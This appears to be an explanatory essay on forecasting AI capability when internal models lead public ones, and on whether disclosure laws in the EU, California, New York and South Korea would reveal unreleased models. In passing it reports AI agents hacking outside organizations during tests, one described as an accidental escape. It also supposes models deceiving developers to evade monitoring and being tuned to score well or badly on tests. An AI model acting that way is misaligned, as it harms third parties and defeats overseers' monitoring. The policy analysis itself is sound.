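Unlike the other sources, anonymous entries on Arena let a forecaster try the model. In late April 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there without a named developer, and many users guessed that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Two similarly named models followed. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, its staff confirmed that one of them had been a version of GPT-4o. Users had correctly spotted a new OpenAI model, but many had guessed the wrong generation. Developers can also enter several variants and release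 only the one that voters like best, or none.

| Evidence | Does it show that a model exists? | Does it date the model? | Does it show how far ahead the model is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | No, only that the company could afford one | No | No |
| Share of code or research done by AI | It shows heavy internal use, often of public models | Only the month measured | Weakly, after several assumptions |
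| Staff descriptions of a model | Usually | Roughly | Direction, but not size |
| Leaked documents | Yes, if genuine | Often | In the developer's own adjectives |
| Anonymous entries | Yes | Within days | Yes, for chat, if the identification is right |

Dated leaks and staff descriptions are the most useful of these for choosing what release delay to assume. The figures on code and research automation are better for judging whether internal progress might speed up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary company releases, so a month without any means little.

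### How a forecast question resolves

A forecast question needs a public source, a date and a rule for resolving it from that source. If a question had asked for OpenAI's best publicly available model on September 2, 2026, the answer would have been GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI released Astra the next day. A forecaster who knew all about Astra but expected its release on September 2 would have been wrong.

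A forecaster could ask, for example, "Will Epoch AI show an ECI of at least 175 for a model that the public could use by June 30, 2027?" The phrase "the public could use" should exclude restricted releases like Mythos Preview. Scores that Epoch posts by July 31 should count, because a model released in late June might not be tested before the end of the month. Epoch refits the index as it adds benchmarks, so the question should specify that the score on the resolution date counts.

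The raw trend is about 15 points a year, based on Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September 2026. This is close to Epoch's own estimate of 14. At that rate, the trend reaches about 178 by the end of June, 300 days after Astra's release. An 80% interval of five points either way would allow for a rate of roughly 10 to 20 points a year and some error in the scores.

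### Correcting the forecast

1. State whether the question concerns public or internal systems. This one concerns public systems. A constant release delay is already in the public series and needs no correction. If the question were about internal systems, the forecaster would have to add the progress made during the delay.

2. Choose a range for the release delay. Given the known delays, two months, with an 80% range of zero to four, seems reasonable for September 2026. At 15 points a year, two months is worth 2.5 points.

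3. Allow the delay to change. The debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic could lengthen it, and competition could shorten it. Suppose the delay grows by one month between September and June, with an 80% range from shrinking by a month and a half to growing by three and a half. Growth of one month lowers the public forecast by about 1.25 points.

4. Widen the interval. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The interval for the public forecast grows from five points either way to about six.

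5. Write down what would narrow it, and in which direction each piece of news would move the estimate.

| | Raw trend | Corrected, public models | Corrected, internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast for June 30, 2027 | 178 | 177 | 181 |
| 80% interval | 173 to 183 | 171 to 183 | 175 to 186 |
| Chance of at least 175 | 80% | 67% | 91% |

The correction barely changes the central forecast, but it changes the probability by 13 points because the threshold of 175 is close to the middle of the range. The correction would make no difference for a threshold of 165, which Astra has already passed. The internal forecast is higher because it adds the two-month delay and isn't affected by later changes in release policy.

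For step 5, the most useful news in the next few weeks would be an ECI score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. A score of 169 or more would put the public record on or above the trend and make a growing delay less likely. If several months pass without a new public record while staff describe much better internal models, the forecaster should lengthen the estimated delay.

Companies have also begun to publish a measure that could help distinguish a longer delay from slower research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, shows Anthropic's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own trend, going back to GPT-3.5, the month before. If companies keep adding unreleased models to these curves, and loss keeps falling while public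 scores stall, a longer delay becomes the more likely explanation. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so progress could accelerate even while the loss curve stays steady.

### Is it better to leave the series alone?

A fair objection is that this adds guesswork to Epoch's scores, which come from tests that other people can inspect. The two-month delay comes from only a handful of dates, and they mark different events. Two careful forecasters could choose different ranges, and someone who already believes that AI companies are hiding a great deal could pick a delay that supports that belief.

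The raw series also contains a guess about the delay before release. Using it to describe internal systems assumes that there is no delay, which the known delays show is wrong. A forecast of public systems assumes instead that the delay won't change. This is more defensible, and may be the best assumption available for a long forecast in a period of steady releases. It is harder to defend in a year when OpenAI cancelled a flagship model shortly before its planned release.

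A sensible compromise is to record both forecasts and see which does better. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If a public model reaches 175 in time, the raw forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and the corrected one 0.11. If none does, the scores are 0.64 and 0.45. One question would prove little, but 30 or 40 would start to show whether the corrections help. Nobody will be able to score the 91% for internal models unless the companies later publish what they had on June 30, so a forecaster should trust that number much less.

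## Would mandatory disclosure close the gaps?

As the laws stood in early December 2026, mandatory disclosure would help regulators much more than trackers. California requires the biggest developers to report on the risks of models they use internally, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027, but those reports go to state officials, not the public. The European Union has stronger powers, but lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover a model that a company tests or uses but doesn't sell. None of these laws requires a company to publish how capable an unreleased model is.

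To put an unreleased model on a chart, a tracker needs to know:

- that the model exists
- when staff began using it
- how much computing went into its training
- how it scores on common tests
- what the company uses it for

A company could provide all of this without revealing the model's parameters, its code or how it was trained.

### What the laws require

| Law | What triggers a duty | Do internal-only models count? | Who gets the reports | What becomes public | Maximum fine |
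|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Disputed | European Commission | A list of these models, minus trade secrets | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signing the code and marketing a model | Probably not before release | European Commission | Summaries, where needed to manage risks | None of its own |
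| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | A safety framework, and a report on each released model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Yes | Department of Financial Services | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
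| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | Probably not | Science ministry | No report on the model | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| US federal law | No general duty | No | Nobody | Nothing | None |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the clearest about internal use. It defines a frontier model by training compute alone, so a model counts even if nobody outside the company can use it. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of such models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

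A summary like that could reveal that a model exists and something about its uses. But the law doesn't require it to include training compute, the date of first use or scores on common tests. The law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests and restricts them to officials who need to see them.

California requires a company to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders, but not when it shares a model mainly for testing. OpenAI would not have had to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a summary of any risk assessments. A system card satisfies this requirement, and most of these companies already publish one, so trackers gain little.

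From 2027, California will also publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents, but it won't include the internal-use reports. The definition of an incident is narrow too, since most kinds require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The summer's hacks of outside organizations by AI agents might count only if a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and did so in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

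New York's law now closely follows California's. New York's originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) had expected. Large developers must report on internal use every three months, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

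The revenue test can exempt the companies that trackers are most likely to miss, those that keep everything internal. A start-up that raised $5 billion, spent $1 billion of it on training a model, and sold nothing would have no revenue, so neither state would require it to report on internal use.

New York could still end up with the more useful law. Its financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to ask for specific facts, such as dates and scores. But quarterly reports would quickly become outdated. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 80% between reports.

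The EU's notification requirement could give the earliest warning. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model before its training ends. Companies must also record the training compute in technical documents that the Commission can request.

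Companies that sign the code of practice must also describe how they have used a model, including in developing and evaluating other models. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this requirement, and Meta didn't sign. However, the description is due when the company puts the model on the market, so a model that stays internal may never have one.

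Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the act's rules on these models. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says a company can be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A company determined to keep a model secret could treat California's fine as a minor expense, though it would also risk a whistleblower exposing the model.

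South Korea's AI act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most compute-intensive systems to assess and manage risks throughout a system's life and to report the results to the science ministry. But it defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it to others, so the act probably doesn't cover purely internal systems. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

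### The US reporting rule that never took effect

The United States once planned a reporting requirement much closer to what a tracker needs. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones, along with safety test results and the locations of large computing clusters. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³ FLOP, low enough to cover the largest biology models.

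In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to collect this information every quarter, covering plans for the next six months. METR sent the bureau suggestions on testing and security that October. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never finished the rule. Even if it had, the reports would have been confidential, so public charts would have looked much the same.

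No general federal reporting duty has replaced it, and the state laws could still lose force. In late 2025, Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one by statute, and under SB 53's own terms, federal law prevails where the two conflict.

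### Does the EU's research exemption cover unreleased models?

The Commission may soon have to answer this question because of the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's AI broke into three outside organizations during tests. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office has been asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

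On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had not opened them two days later, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The law may apply differently to a company testing an unfinished model than to one whose staff use a finished model for everyday work.

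The companies have a good argument about testing, because the act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and legal experts have questioned whether the act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

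The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that hacks a real company is operating in the real world. But the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an accidental escape. The Commission could also reply that released models caused two of Anthropic's three breaches. If those models were already on the market at the time, an exemption for work done before marketing is a weak defense.

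Everyday internal use is harder to exempt. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments on both sides. The argument for exempting internal models is that the act regulates general-purpose models once a company puts them on the market, and using a model internally doesn't seem to do that. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

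The argument for including internal models is that companies usually build a model into a larger system, such as a coding agent with access to files and computers, before staff can use it. The act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and Recital 97, an explanatory passage, says that a model inside such a system should count as being on the market. An internal coding agent could therefore bring its model under the act.

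Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that sorts a company's expense claims might qualify. An agent that writes the code for the next commercial model probably wouldn't, since the company is using it to make a product.

A separate exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow because the act treats product-oriented research differently, and he draws on EU chemicals law to suggest where the line between the two might be. That law counts work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would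 be exempt, but one that improves the company's training methods would not.

The analogy is imperfect because scientific projects can be large, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and a discovery made for its own sake can end up in the next product. EU privacy law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. Pistillo calls the act's application to internal use an open question.

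The text seems to support Pistillo's reading for models that staff in Europe use every day, and the companies' reading for ordinary pre-release tests. If so, the Commission has chosen a difficult first case. A company whose staff used a model only in San Francisco could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU, although the act might still apply if European colleagues used the output. A broad reading would therefore give companies a reason to keep their European staff away from the newest models.

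Trackers would benefit most from a decision that the duty to notify covers internal models. The Commission must publish a list of models that meet the criteria, so an unreleased model could appear on it, unless the company persuaded officials that the model's existence was a trade secret. The list wouldn't have to include test scores. Any company facing a large fine would probably appeal, so a final answer could take years.

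### Voluntary reports and trusted reviewers

Unlike the disclosures the laws require, Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover the company's models as a group instead of accompanying a launch, so they can include a model that never goes on sale. Outsiders learned about Model 2 from these reports, which gave its uses and some test scores but not its training compute or the date staff began using it. A law could adopt this format, require the missing facts, and replace the company's own test with a common one.

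A company can stop publishing voluntary reports, redact what it likes and choose which measures to include. Outside checks can also be slow. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report on October 20 and November 5, when the July models described in the report were no longer new.

A trusted reviewer can sometimes publish what a company won't. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* adds that METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve what appeared in public. According to METR, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

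In that exercise, as Pistillo quotes it, METR found that the internal frontier was on average about two months ahead of the public frontier. No disclosure law has yet given the public such a figure. It is better evidence than a list of launch dates because METR had access to the unreleased models. But it is an average across companies for a single month, February 16 to March 16, so it can't show whether the gap was growing.

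METR has also made several proposals about disclosure:

- In January 2025, METR argued that companies should test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, disclose their policies for internal models, and protect whistleblowers much better.
- METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) advised the US government that March to prepare a reporting duty for large training runs and to measure how much of their research developers had automated.
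- In June 2025, METR proposed that companies share more about training and about the abilities of internal models. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarizes the options as telling governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.
- The current proposal from METR asks for evidence on internal incidents and what may be hiding worse ones, on whether a company's agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI is speeding up research.

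Forecasters would benefit most from the evidence on research speed. The rest is mainly about safety, and a model's safety doesn't indicate whether it is ahead of its rivals.

Each possible recipient of disclosures has a drawback. A government can compel answers and compare companies, but it may classify or withhold what it learns. Outside researchers can check the measurements, but a company that chooses them could exclude its critics. An intermediary like METR can't do its assessments without companies' continued cooperation. METR says it takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to models.

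### Arguments against disclosure

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. A rival that knew a model's training compute and test scores could estimate how efficient the developer's methods were, and might copy the developer's strategy. This objection is reasonable against publishing everything immediately, but much weaker against publishing dates and scores a year late or giving them to a regulator in confidence. Delaney and Acharya note that at least one leading company has called for mandatory disclosure. A mandate can benefit a company that already reports voluntarily, because its rivals then have to reveal as much as it does.

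Trade-secret exemptions can also defeat the purpose of mandatory disclosure. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This lets the state check for abuse later, but anyone compiling a public tracker now still can't see the redacted information.

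Security is a more serious objection. Thieves can learn what to look for from a public entry for an unusually capable model, and METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives the model some protection. A regulator or reviewer that holds reports from every company would also be an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

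Delaney and Acharya reply that foreign governments already have strong reasons to steal internal models, while the US government knows too little about those models to help protect them. They favor reporting to government, not full publication. For trackers, delaying disclosure would solve much of the problem, because a thief would gain little from learning that a company had a certain model a year ago if the public can now use a better one.

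Some people also worry that publishing a company's lead would make its rivals race to catch up. That would happen if the lead were larger than they had thought. But rumors can also exaggerate a lead, and a company that learns its rival is two months ahead rather than six has less reason to cut corners. Rivals already know something about each other's progress, because companies advertise their most impressive unreleased results. There is little evidence on whether disclosure would increase or reduce racing overall.

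The main objection for measurement is that disclosure gives companies a reason not to measure. METR acknowledges this risk. California asks for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The law limits this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing risks, including those from internal use. But each company writes its own framework and could make it undemanding.

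A better safeguard would be to require every covered company to put each model through a short set of common tests, run or checked by an outsider, when the model first goes into wide internal use. The law shouldn't specify the tests, because newer models would soon make them obsolete, but it could name a body to replace them as needed and keep some of the questions private. Companies couldn't skip the tests, though they could still tune a model to do well or badly on them, and testing would cost more than the current reports.

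### What would stay hidden

Western governments have little legal power over developers that don't do business in the West. The EU can act against a Chinese company that offers a model to Europeans, but not against one that uses its best model only for its own research in Beijing. China's register covers services offered to the public, so that model wouldn't appear there either. If only Western companies had to disclose their internal models, comparisons between countries could become less accurate. A chart with American internal models and Chinese public ones would exaggerate the American lead by the length of the Chinese release delay.

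Military systems are mostly exempt. The EU's AI Act excludes AI made or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and South Korea's act has a similar exemption. California's SB 53 leaves lawful federal government activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company might therefore have to report on a model's internal use but not on the version it adapted for an intelligence agency.

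Compute thresholds leave out some models that are close to the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 was only a few months behind the best American models. DeepSeek built it on V3, whose training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Most scientific models also fall below the thresholds, as do all the biology models whose training compute is known.

A fixed threshold also catches less over time if developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A model that needs just over 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years, and California's law would not cover a new model with the same ability. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

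Confidential reports don't change the charts, even when a company reports everything the law requires. Regulators could publish averages, as METR did for its four participants. If the average lead were two months, a company with a one-month lead could work out that the other three averaged about 2.3 months, but that wouldn't reveal much about any one of them. California's legislature would probably have to change the law before the state could publish such a figure. New York may not need to change its law because, according to Alston & Bird, its new AI office can write rules and must publish an annual report on AI safety.
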